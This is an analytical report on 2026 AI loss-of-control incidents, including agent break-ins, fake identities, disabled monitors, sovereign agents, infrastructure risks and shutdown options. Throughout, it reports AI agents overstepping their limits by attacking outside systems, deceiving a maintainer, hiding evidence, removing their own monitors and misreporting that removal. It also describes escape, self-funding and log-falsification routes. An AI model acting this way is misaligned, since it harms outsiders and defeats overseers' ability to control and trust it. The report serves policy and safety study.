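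In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they were using was a simulation. Researchers then tested whether that belief explained the behavior. They restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its transcript and added clues that its surroundings were real. The model more readily acknowledged possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed single pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of the model that had not done the preceding work, and these copies were much more likely to recognize a real system.

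Anthropic now attributes the break-ins to this biased reasoning and to recklessness. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned one. The internal model decided to stop, but it kept attacking in most reruns, which makes that decision less reassuring.

### Fake identities in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times in July with seven different models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and disabled the developers' safeguards against hacking. Some agents went beyond the intended scope of the test, but none had to escape from anything to do so. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

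In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

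On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. The activity had begun three days earlier. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI has found no real-world harm from the incident. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public, suspicious of it, opened it only in an isolated environment. But AISI thinks several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

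Anthropic's finding of no concealment may well be accurate for its own four incidents, but the British test gives reason not to generalize from it. In that test, the same model hid evidence of its actions, and agents used each other's work.

### Cases outside hacking tests

Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to attack anything. A case in Australia, involving another company's model, shows that an agent can break into a system without being told to. In June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. According to the AI Incident Database, it reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks, entered nonpublic areas of the government's Medicare statistics service, read files there and wrote others to an internal server. Officials were not aware of it accessing any personal Medicare information.

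OpenAI did not tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay, which meant that the forensic investigation began about three months after the breach. Hollingworth reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) that three other government systems might also have been compromised.

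In October, agents doing routine programming inside OpenAI weakened the systems meant to monitor them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases. On October 3, an agent repairing some software switched off automatic alerts to the security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched a chat history, and it took this as a reason to silence the alerts too. On October 6, OpenAI discovered that another agent, which was moving a program to a new setting, had removed the program's monitor to make the code match an example. The agent then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

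Neither case is known to have caused outside harm. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards before interpreting their instructions as permission to remove them. OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

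Agents also overstep in small matters. ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, highlighted an AI assistant that had booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change.

### Human mistakes and model behavior

People made mistakes in nearly all of these cases, and those mistakes could be mistaken for the whole explanation.

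| Case | What people did | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Set impossible tasks, gave agents shared credentials and let the test continue after an alert | Organized without permission, attacked an outside company and faked some records |
| Anthropic's tests | Left the internet connected while telling the model it was not, and set no limits on targets | Discounted signs that the targets were real and kept attacking |
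| AISI's test | Allowed internet access without forbidding action against outsiders, and gave some agents a misleading prompt | Invented identities, tried to deceive a maintainer and disguised earlier activity |
| Medicare portal | Took about three months to inform the government | Went around repeated access blocks |
| OpenAI's monitors | Gave routine instructions and left agents able to change the monitoring | Treated the instructions as permission, and in one case lied about the result |

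Better engineering would have prevented much of the damage. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The models' behavior also matters, because a model with an open connection does not have to use it to attack anyone.

AISI's figures imply that, under the same conditions, Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 percent). The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. A difference this large is hard to explain by the test alone, although the comparison is imperfect. The runs were not fully independent, since some agents used what others had left behind, and the misleading prompt affected only some runs. AISI also notes that Mythos 5 sometimes overstepped even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

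Anthropic found a similar pattern when it rebuilt parts of the incidents as simulations. In a challenge with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The lower rate suggests that developers can reduce the problem, but the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that they were in a simulation. Because they were correct, the result is weaker evidence of what they would do to a real target.

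Clearer instructions help with some models but not others. When researchers added clues that the attack lacked authorization, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Agents in the Hugging Face attack were explicitly told to use only the intended flaw, but they worked hard to get around that rule.

### Warning shot, recklessness or bad engineering

OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). In its technical report, OpenAI describes the agents' actions as a byproduct of trying to solve the test and concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. California's lawsuit places more of the responsibility on the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. These positions are compatible,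 because an event can be both a warning about what future models might do and a failure to act on earlier warnings.

Some critics object to describing the agents as "rogue". Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* for separating what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

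The critics are right about motive. Every agent seems to have been working on its task or helping others with theirs, and none is known to have pursued power or survival for its own sake. "Rogue" is the wrong word if it implies a private agenda. But the employee spoke in July, a month before METR reported that agents had recognized the attack as unethical and joined it anyway. If the agents had merely been doing what their designers allowed, they would not have needed to reason their way past an ethical objection. Anthropic's word, "recklessness", fits the evidence better, as long as it does not rule out deception.

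Pinsent Masons, a law firm, noted that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to advertise powerful products, but two facts make that doubtful. Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and a government institute that sells no models reported similar behavior.

AISI and Anthropic disagree on the more practical question of what to fix. Containment limits what an agent can reach, whereas control, as used here, also requires that people can direct what it does. AISI argues that good containment should not depend on whether a model respects its limits. Anthropic agrees that containment needs strengthening but says that Claude should behave well even when containment fails. A company needs both strong containment and a well-behaved model. The Medicare agent, for example, needed access to the outside world for its research,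 so enclosing it in a sandbox would have made it useless.

### Whether anyone could still stop them

All of these cases are deviations on the scale devised by Stix and colleagues, and none of the organizations has reported losses near the threshold for a bounded loss of control. The Hugging Face attack fits the label least well, because a deviation is supposed to be easy to contain and OpenAI's first attempt at containment lasted about three days. Human oversight failed to constrain the agents for almost two weeks in July. That meets RAND's definition if the consequences were potentially catastrophic, which seems doubtful for this attack but less so for the same behavior in a more capable system.

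No agent is known to have kept running after its operators tried to shut it down. AISI's runs stopped when staff ended them. OpenAI paused an internal model built for long tasks after it took unwanted actions, and later restored limited access (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reported that by July 23 it had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible, but then found another version still in light use and stopped it on July 29. There is no indication that this version had concealed itself.

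Some of what the agents learned and built outlasted them. The agents that set up the new message board on July 8 had been trained while the old one existed, which may be why they thought of it. On July 19, agents running on a different model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access. Shutting down every running agent would have stopped the activity for the moment but left the keys for the next group.

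No agent is known to have supported itself outside its operator's systems. Mythos 5 came closest to looking for money. During the package attack, it tried to use credentials for payment services and searched for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. When that failed, it found a free email provider. The money would have served the task, not the model's survival, but an agent trying to stay online would need the same skills. OpenAI's agents used other organizations' accounts and machines to store files and run commands, but the models themselves apparently stayed on OpenAI's chips, so OpenAI could stop them by shutting down its own computers.

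Earlier in the year, METR used the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI to study whether agents could start rogue deployments, in which they run without authorization. It concluded that agents could plausibly start small ones but could not make them robust against an active effort to shut them down. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* summarizes that finding, and the summer's events mostly support it. Platformer, a technology newsletter, has raised the concern that more capable agents could entrench themselves in a developer's infrastructure, citing the administrator access that agents gained at OpenAI between July 13 and 19. Such access would help agents start an unauthorized deployment, though the agents at OpenAI are not known to have used it for that.

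Most of the delay in these incidents came before anyone tried to stop an agent. AISI took three days to notice the problem, OpenAI took 12 days after the new message board appeared, and Anthropic took about seven months with Opus 4.6. A better off-switch would have made little difference then, because nobody knew they had a reason to use it. On June 27, however, OpenAI's staff had traced the alert to the agents and let the test continue.

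## How an uncontrolled system could threaten a country

*On the Loose*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own chips, so somebody could always have unplugged them. Most arguments that loss of control threatens national security concern a system that can't be unplugged because it runs somewhere its operators can't reach. A system inside an army or a power company is an exception, since it could do great damage in minutes without running anywhere else.

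### What a system needs to run without its operators

To keep running after its operators want it stopped, a system needs chips and money to pay for them. It also needs accounts with cloud providers and payment services, and a copy of itself somewhere its operators don't control. It could steal some computing power instead of paying for it, but with a greater risk of discovery.

The billing agent could copy itself without copying its model. It could move its plans and notes to a rented server and pay a developer for access to a model, but the developer could then stop it by closing the account. To run without depending on a developer, the agent would need its own copy of a model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but those of a closed model would have to leak or be stolen.

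Hayum, Egan and Withers wrote *Sovereign Agents*, a report on such systems, for the Center for a New American Security in the fall of 2026. According to *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post that summarizes it, the report distinguishes persistent agents from sovereign ones. Both run outside human control, but a persistent agent still has a fixed goal, while a sovereign agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. If the billing agent kept running on a rented server and correcting invoices after the company had canceled the project, it would be persistent. If it dropped the invoices and took other work to pay for the server, it would be close to sovereign.

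By the report's definition, a sovereign agent can at least keep itself hosted and revise its own directives. It would be far harder to deal with if it could also acquire resources, copy itself, coordinate its copies, resist shutdown and improve itself. The agents in the 2026 incidents had fixed goals, so by this definition they were at most persistent, not sovereign.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe a similar path in four levels. The weakness of an agent changes at each one.

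| Level | What the agent can do | How people could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with tools that a human sponsor pays for | End the process or revoke its credentials |
| 2. Self-funded | Hold money and earn enough to cover its costs | Shut down the machine or account on which it depends |
| 3. Persistent | Start copies of itself on new machines | Remove copies faster than new ones appear |
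| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Change its methods and tools when conditions change | Remove copies faster than they appear, while they adapt |

An agent reaches the second level when its expected income at least covers its costs. Qu and colleagues count the cost of running the model, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees, and failed attempts. In one of their examples, an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $1.19 an hour, probably not enough to rent one advanced AI chip around the clock.

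Agents have become much better at paid work since then. The Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. But completing a project is easier than running a business. Qu and colleagues note that such tests use isolated tasks, whereas an independent agent would have to find customers, pass identity checks, avoid being banned or scammed, and change its work when prices fell.

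The third level depends on whether the system copies itself faster than defenders remove the copies. Suppose each copy starts another every 10 days on average, and defenders remove each copy after an average of 20 days. The population then grows by about 5 percent a day and doubles in two weeks. If defenders cut the removal time to five days, the population halves every week. Even in the growing case, a population that starts from a single copy has a 50 percent chance of dying out, because defenders may happen to remove the first few copies before they spread. If it starts from ten copies, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent, so defenders are much more likely to eliminate the system if they detect it early.

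These figures assume that defenders find copies one at a time. They might stop many at once if a payment company froze a shared wallet or a cloud provider learned to recognize the agent's software. Copying also costs money, so the number of copies cannot grow faster than their income or thefts allow.

Some infrastructure would make an uncontrolled system harder to remove. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026), a different work from the CNAS report of the same title, examines agents that run on blockchains, on crowdsourced computers, and in sealed areas of a processor that the machine's owner cannot inspect. Such an agent may be impossible for any one party to terminate, and responsibility for it spreads across designers, hardware providers and investors. On the platform Spore.fun, agents issue digital tokens to raise money and create further agents, and even the people who deploy them cannot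 stop them alone.

Hu and Rong also describe Truth Terminal, an AI social media account that received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Its supporters then launched a related token that was briefly valued at $1 billion. These examples show that some people will deliberately build or fund software that is hard to stop. They are poor evidence that an agent could support itself through ordinary work, since this money came from an investor and speculators.

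Hyperdimensional says that today's best systems may already have the abilities that Qu and colleagues describe, and that truly sovereign agents are inevitable. The CNAS report is slightly more cautious: "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon." Most of the individual abilities exist, but an agent would have to combine them for months while companies tried to remove it, and no public evidence shows that one has done this. The claim of inevitability is easier to defend for deliberate releases, because the essay's author has met people, some of them well funded, who say they intend to release such agents.

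### Attacks on critical infrastructure

A system that could survive on its own would not necessarily threaten a country. To threaten one through its power grid or water supply, the system would need access to the right network and enough skill to disrupt operations. It would also have to avoid detection while it prepared, and cause damage that was hard to undo.

In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. An attack on office computers can sometimes cause more disruption. In 2021, criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They are not known to have reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down itself, and filling stations on the East Coast ran out of fuel.

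Software can do damage on this scale without any capacity to plan. NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers aimed at Ukraine in 2017, spread worldwide and caused about $10 billion in damage, by a White House estimate. That is about seven times the minimum that Stix and colleagues use for a bounded loss of control. Unlike NotPetya, an AI agent could choose its targets and find new ways in when defenders closed the old ones.

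The best recent evidence on whether an AI system could break into a network by itself comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest simulated company network so far, which has stronger security than its first and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run, doing original security research along the way. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, failed every time. The first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network was Claude Mythos Preview, which did so only in April.

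Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate below about 78 percent would be unlikely to succeed in all 12.

Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack, and they matter to different degrees.

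- **Safeguards were off.** This makes the result a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do with the public model. It matters less for loss of control, because some safeguards run on the developer's servers and would not travel with a stolen copy of the weights.
- **There were no active defenders.** A real company might have noticed the intruder and locked it out, so this is probably the most important limitation.
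- **A setup error gave the models extra starting access.** A real attacker would have had to obtain that access first, which could take anything from minutes to months.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides evidence on the second condition. It found that Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at discovering and exploiting software flaws, solving 100 percent of those challenges compared with Sol's 85 percent. Astra was barely better at evading detection, which Zero Energy did not test, scoring 52 percent to Sol's 51 percent.

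Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The AI Security Institute says its result supports rating both models "Critical" for cyber risk. OpenAI uses this rating for a model that can either build working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. Much of the apparent disagreement probably depends on how well protected a target must be to count as hardened. Many real networks are less well protected than either organization's hardest targets.

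Controlling machinery is also different from breaking into an office network, and the institute has a separate simulation of an industrial control system, called Cooling Tower. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to pass it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Current models can therefore do each part of an infrastructure attack in simulation, though they do some parts unreliably. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to Zero Energy by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now.

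### Help with biological weapons

A biological attack requires physical work, so even a very knowledgeable system would need somebody to obtain materials and handle them in a laboratory. It could look for a willing partner, or hire people who did not understand what they were contributing to. The project page for *Self-Sovereign Agent* mentions RentaHuman, a platform where agents can already hire people for tasks in the physical world. But each additional person or supplier might become suspicious, and practical laboratory skill is difficult to teach through written instructions.

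It is also unclear why an uncontrolled system would seek such a weapon. None of the agents in the 2026 incidents had a goal that mass death would have served. It is more plausible that a person who wants the weapon would get help from an AI system. That would be misuse, and it could happen even with a well-controlled system if the developer's safeguards were weak.

Loss of control would make this case worse because the developer could no longer intervene. A company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for them and close a customer's account, but nobody could do this for a system that sold its services from rented servers. Hyperdimensional expects many independent agents to turn to crime, since it can pay better than ordinary online work, and some of them might also sell dangerous advice. This route requires an AI system with expert knowledge and no effective safeguards,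 a human partner with the necessary skill and intent, and a failure by everyone who supplies the materials.

### Military failures and mistaken attacks

A military agent would start with access to sensitive systems that a civilian agent would have to break into. Its owners might also have designed it to hide in enemy networks, move between machines and keep working when cut off from its commanders. Those features are useful in a cyber operation, but they are also most of what a system needs to run without its operators.

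The White House's cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" to defend and disrupt networks, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. Losing control of an agent in such a program would threaten the country if the agent could affect weapons or essential networks and could act before a person had time to intervene. Requiring human approval would provide little protection if officers approved recommendations faster than they could check them.

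In 2026, US forces in the Middle East came close to boarding a Chinese ship after an intelligence report, prepared with the help of AI, indicated that it carried components for nuclear weapons. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing CNN, attributes the mistake to an analyst who misidentified the cargo. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) adds that this happened during a war in the region. People were still directing the operation, so this was an ordinary error rather than a loss of control. But it shows how an error could pass from a computer to a military operation, and the false report nearly caused a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

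An uncontrolled system could cause a similar confrontation without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent escapes from a laboratory in one country and breaks into a rival's power grid. The rival's investigators find a highly skilled intrusion and trace it to servers in the first country. That country's government denies ordering the attack, but the denial is unconvincing because a guilty government would also deny it. The denial would be even less convincing if the laboratory had not yet noticed that the agent had escaped.

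That delay is realistic, since OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face did. However, a crisis would probably become a war only if the two countries were already hostile, the attack looked like preparation for a larger one, and leaders felt unable to wait for better evidence. States have usually responded to cyberattacks without military force. The greatest danger is an intrusion into systems that also support nuclear forces, because leaders may believe they have only minutes to decide how to respond.

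The same confusion could help a government that had ordered an attack. Once people know that AI agents sometimes escape, that government could blame the attack on one. Other governments would then have more reason to doubt a state that truthfully said its agent had escaped.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, lists uncontrolled AI as a danger alongside rival states and rogue actors such as terrorists, because a response to one can make another worse. A government that thinks only about its rivals has a reason to race them, and may accept a greater chance of losing control as a result. If it thinks only about accidents, it may slow down while a rival gains a decisive advantage.

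If a state builds superintelligence, it may be able to dominate every other country, or it may lose control of the system, which could then endanger them all. Other countries have a reason to stop the project in either case. Hendrycks and colleagues use this reasoning to propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

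1. A state considers a project that could give it overwhelming power or escape its control, such as handing AI research over to AI systems.
2. Its rivals can find out through espionage, since such a project needs large data centers and many employees.
3. The rivals can sabotage it, at first covertly by interfering with training, then by open cyberattacks and in the last resort by bombing the data centers.
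4. The state expects this and does not begin, or keeps the project within limits its rivals can accept.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the major AI powers are already roughly in this position, because attacking a data center is much easier than protecting one. To keep the arrangement stable, they want states to make clear which actions would provoke sabotage, build data centers far from cities, and develop ways to check one another's projects.

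This could discourage a government from an openly reckless project, but it would do much less about accidental loss of control. The Hugging Face attack grew out of a routine test, which no rival would have identified as a bid for superintelligence. Once a system has copied itself elsewhere, bombing the place where it began or threatening its former owners will not stop it or bring it back.

Deterrence by sabotage could also increase the risk of mistaken attribution. If two countries have announced that they may attack each other's data centers, damage caused by an escaped agent will look like the expected attack. Sabotage might also contribute to a loss of control, for example by disabling a laboratory's monitoring along with its training. Hendrycks and colleagues call for clear rules and mutual checks, which would address part of this problem, but adequate checks do not yet exist.

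### Five warning levels

Deterrence, shutdown and defense all depend on somebody noticing a problem in time. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. Analysts list the signs they would expect before a particular threat, such as troop movements before an invasion, and then look for those signs.

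The seven listed signs of loss of control are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behavior, unauthorized acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in a model's behavior. Five warning levels above a baseline of zero describe how far these signs have spread.

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs in research, testing or ordinary use |
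| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several research findings about the same sign |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in ordinary use, with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, with three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls that no longer work, corrections that have no effect, and large-scale harm that is hard to contain |

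Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that by February 2026 all seven signs had appeared across experiments, academic research and real deployments. That would mean the world was already at Level 2 or above before the summer's incidents.

The later incidents are harder to place on the scale. Mythos 5's use of fake identities in the British test combined several signs with concealment, which fits Level 4. But it happened during a test, which suggests Level 1, and nobody has found real harm. The scale is based on the assumption that a test is safer than ordinary use, which may not be true of a test with an open internet connection. The scale would be easier to apply if it had separate ratings for how serious the behavior was, how often it occurred and whether people could still correct it.

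The top level also comes too late to serve as a warning, because by definition corrections have already stopped working. A government would need to decide in advance what to do at Levels 3 and 4. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues leave specific countermeasures to later papers, but they do identify one obstacle. In two exercises they ran to simulate AI crises, participants had a poor understanding of what a loss of control would involve.

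### Objections to the security argument

A system that runs on rented chips leaves bills, login records and network traffic, so hiding for long may be difficult. Hyperdimensional considers the cost of computing the only limit on the spread of such agents that is inherent in the technology. An agent can remain fairly inconspicuous by staying small, but growing gives investigators more to find. This trade-off is a strong objection to scenarios in which millions of copies quietly take over the internet.

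Detecting an uncontrolled system by the traces it leaves is a weaker defense against a single damaging attack. GPT-6.2 Astra usually needed less than $200 of computing to compromise Zero Energy, an amount a cloud provider would be unlikely to notice. Traces also help only when somebody looks for them. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, even though it already had the transcripts. Evidence of an escaped agent would be divided among companies in several countries, and none of them might see enough to recognize the problem.

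Hyperdimensional proposes making agents easier to trace by giving each one a permanent identifier that links it to a responsible person or marks it as independent if it has none. Companies could then refuse to deal with independent agents that broke the law. The identification system this would require does not exist. The essay opposes a complete ban on independent agents because it would drive the harmless ones into crime. That may be right about incentives, but an agent that nobody can stop is outside human control even if it obeys the law, and it might not continue to obey it.

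Another objection is that defenders have AI too. They can use the same models legally, they know their own networks, and they can fix weaknesses before an attacker finds them. Hyperdimensional calls it plausible that the world would be better off with more open-weight models, because people could use them to defend themselves. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which suggests that good defenses still work.

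Many organizations do not have good defenses. A large bank can buy the newest tools and hire people to use them, while a small water company may take months to install an ordinary software update, and an attacker can choose the weaker target. Defensive AI agents also need broad access to the networks they protect, so losing control of one would itself be serious. AI will probably help most organizations defend themselves in the long run, but the transition could leave essential services exposed for years.

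Treating AI as a security threat could also make the threat worse. Officials who see AI development mainly as a contest with other states may rush to deploy military agents and excuse companies from ordinary safety rules. They may also classify reports of accidents, which could lead other developers to repeat the same mistakes. This objection is the most serious of the three because the harm could occur even if no AI system ever escaped.

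A government can take a security threat seriously without keeping it secret. According to Hermes, the CNAS report calls for mandatory incident reporting, legal liability for people who release sovereign agents, and a partnership between governments and companies modeled on the Conficker Working Group. That group formed in 2009 to fight a worm that had infected millions of computers. It largely kept the worm's makers from using those computers, although many stayed infected for years. Its success depended on competing companies sharing what they knew, which would have been much harder if the information had been classified. Governments might not choose this kind of response, and they would have more reason to choose secrecy if the escaped system were their own.

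Hermes also objects that the threat described in the CNAS report goes beyond the evidence, but finds its recommendations useful. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues answer this kind of doubt by arguing that even a 5 percent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. They use the 5 percent as a threshold for concern, not an estimate of the risk. Their reasoning is sound for inexpensive precautions, such as reporting incidents and protecting water systems, which would be worthwhile even if the worst case never happened. A control built into every advanced AI chip would cost more and carry its own risks, so it needs stronger justification, including evidence that simpler ways of stopping a system would fail.

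## Why existing ways of shutting a system down may fail

Switching off an AI system is easy when it runs on a known machine whose owner wants to stop it. "You literally unplug a cable," says the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a Scientific American article. Vermeer thinks local measures could be enough for incidents like those of 2026, but says doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible. The hard questions arise in between, when officials could find the machines but the people who run them can't or won't switch them off.

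### The six rungs

Colgan and colleagues list the possible responses in escalating order, ending with cutting the power, which is the least precise and most costly. The times in the third column are rough estimates based partly on the incidents of 2026.

| Rung | Who acts | How quickly | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer, deployer | Minutes to months | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
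| 2. Disconnect the system or revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | Minutes, for known accounts | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Hours | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data center operator | Minutes if the operator agrees, much longer if a court has to order it | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
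| 5. Compel companies to cut the network | Internet carriers and exchanges, data center operator | Probably days | A single missed connection keeps the system online, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut the power from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Slow under present law | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses machines abroad |

Every other step in shutting a system down depends on first detecting the problem. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitoring caught eight attacks in every trial, 12 in only some trials, and 20 in none. Repeating the check would therefore have helped with the 12 attacks it sometimes caught, but not with the 20 it always missed.

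Under the procedure OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face attack, an AI monitor reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The requirement to pause matters as much as the earlier alert, because in June OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the right agents but let them continue. The monitor still depends on agents writing down their reasoning, which newer models may not do.

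MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that can halt a single request, one agent or a customer's entire account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the shutdown works even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for credentials the product manages, but the product could hardly block an account the agent had secretly opened elsewhere.

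Shutting a system down through its developer works well when the developer runs the model on its own servers. It fails if someone else is running the model from weights they stole, downloaded lawfully or licensed for private use. Officials then have to deal with whoever runs the building that houses the computers and, if that fails, with every company that connects the building to the internet. Cutting those connections would stop the system from reaching anyone, but it would not stop the system from running.

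Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could itself cause several of the six rungs to fail. It could feed its operators false monitoring data so that they notice nothing wrong, or break into the computers that would carry a shutdown order. If each rung failed independently in one emergency out of ten, all six would fail together once in a million emergencies. But if one emergency in 100 involved a system able to defeat the whole ladder, the ladder would fail at least once in 100 emergencies, however many rungs it had.

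### A cyber agent on leased machines

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case. A mid-sized company licenses a leading developer's model for private use and fine-tunes it (trains it further) for commercial cyber operations. The company runs the resulting agent on leased machines in a colocation data center, which many businesses share.

Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals. It demands payments that it describes as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the people trying to keep it out. The lower rungs fail one after another:

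- **Monitoring** shows nothing, because the agent gives the company falsified logs.
- **Revoking credentials** does not work, because the agent has created new ones through the company's verified billing account and nobody has a full list.
- **Shutting down the model** is beyond the developer's power. Its license restricts what the company may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the agent or the machines.

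Each of these steps is realistic. Agents in the 2026 incidents faked some of their recorded actions, created administrator accounts and edited records of earlier activity to make it look harmless. No known agent has combined all this with weeks of extortion.

Once the company learned the truth, it could stop the agent by switching off the machines it leases. The authorities would need to escalate only if the company refused or did not believe them. The company might well hesitate, since its own logs show nothing wrong, the agent is bringing in money, and admitting the problem could expose it to lawsuits from several hundred victims. The data center's operator would have a similar problem, because it would be cutting off a paying customer on the word of outsiders. A court order could settle the matter but would take time.

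The scenario is deliberately moderate. Colgan and colleagues expect officials to push past legal obstacles quickly in a civilizational emergency. Officials would feel most bound by ordinary procedure in a moderate case like this one, which is also where a power cut would be most useful.

Even then, the agent must not be able to move. Colgan and colleagues caution that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if a system can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. In other words, a shutdown succeeds only if

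time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out < time to move

AISI took about three days to notice its runaway test and less than an hour to end it. Colgan and colleagues say some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device. But an agent that depends on its own copy of a large model can run in far fewer places, because the model needs many advanced chips.

### Why cutting the power may not stop the computers

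Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. For example, it may be hard to find where the agent is running, the site may have backup power, or there may be legal and institutional uncertainties.

Cutting grid power to a data center may not interrupt an AI agent running there, because data centers are designed to keep running through outages. They have batteries that take over at once and generators that start soon afterward, often with enough fuel for a day or more. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

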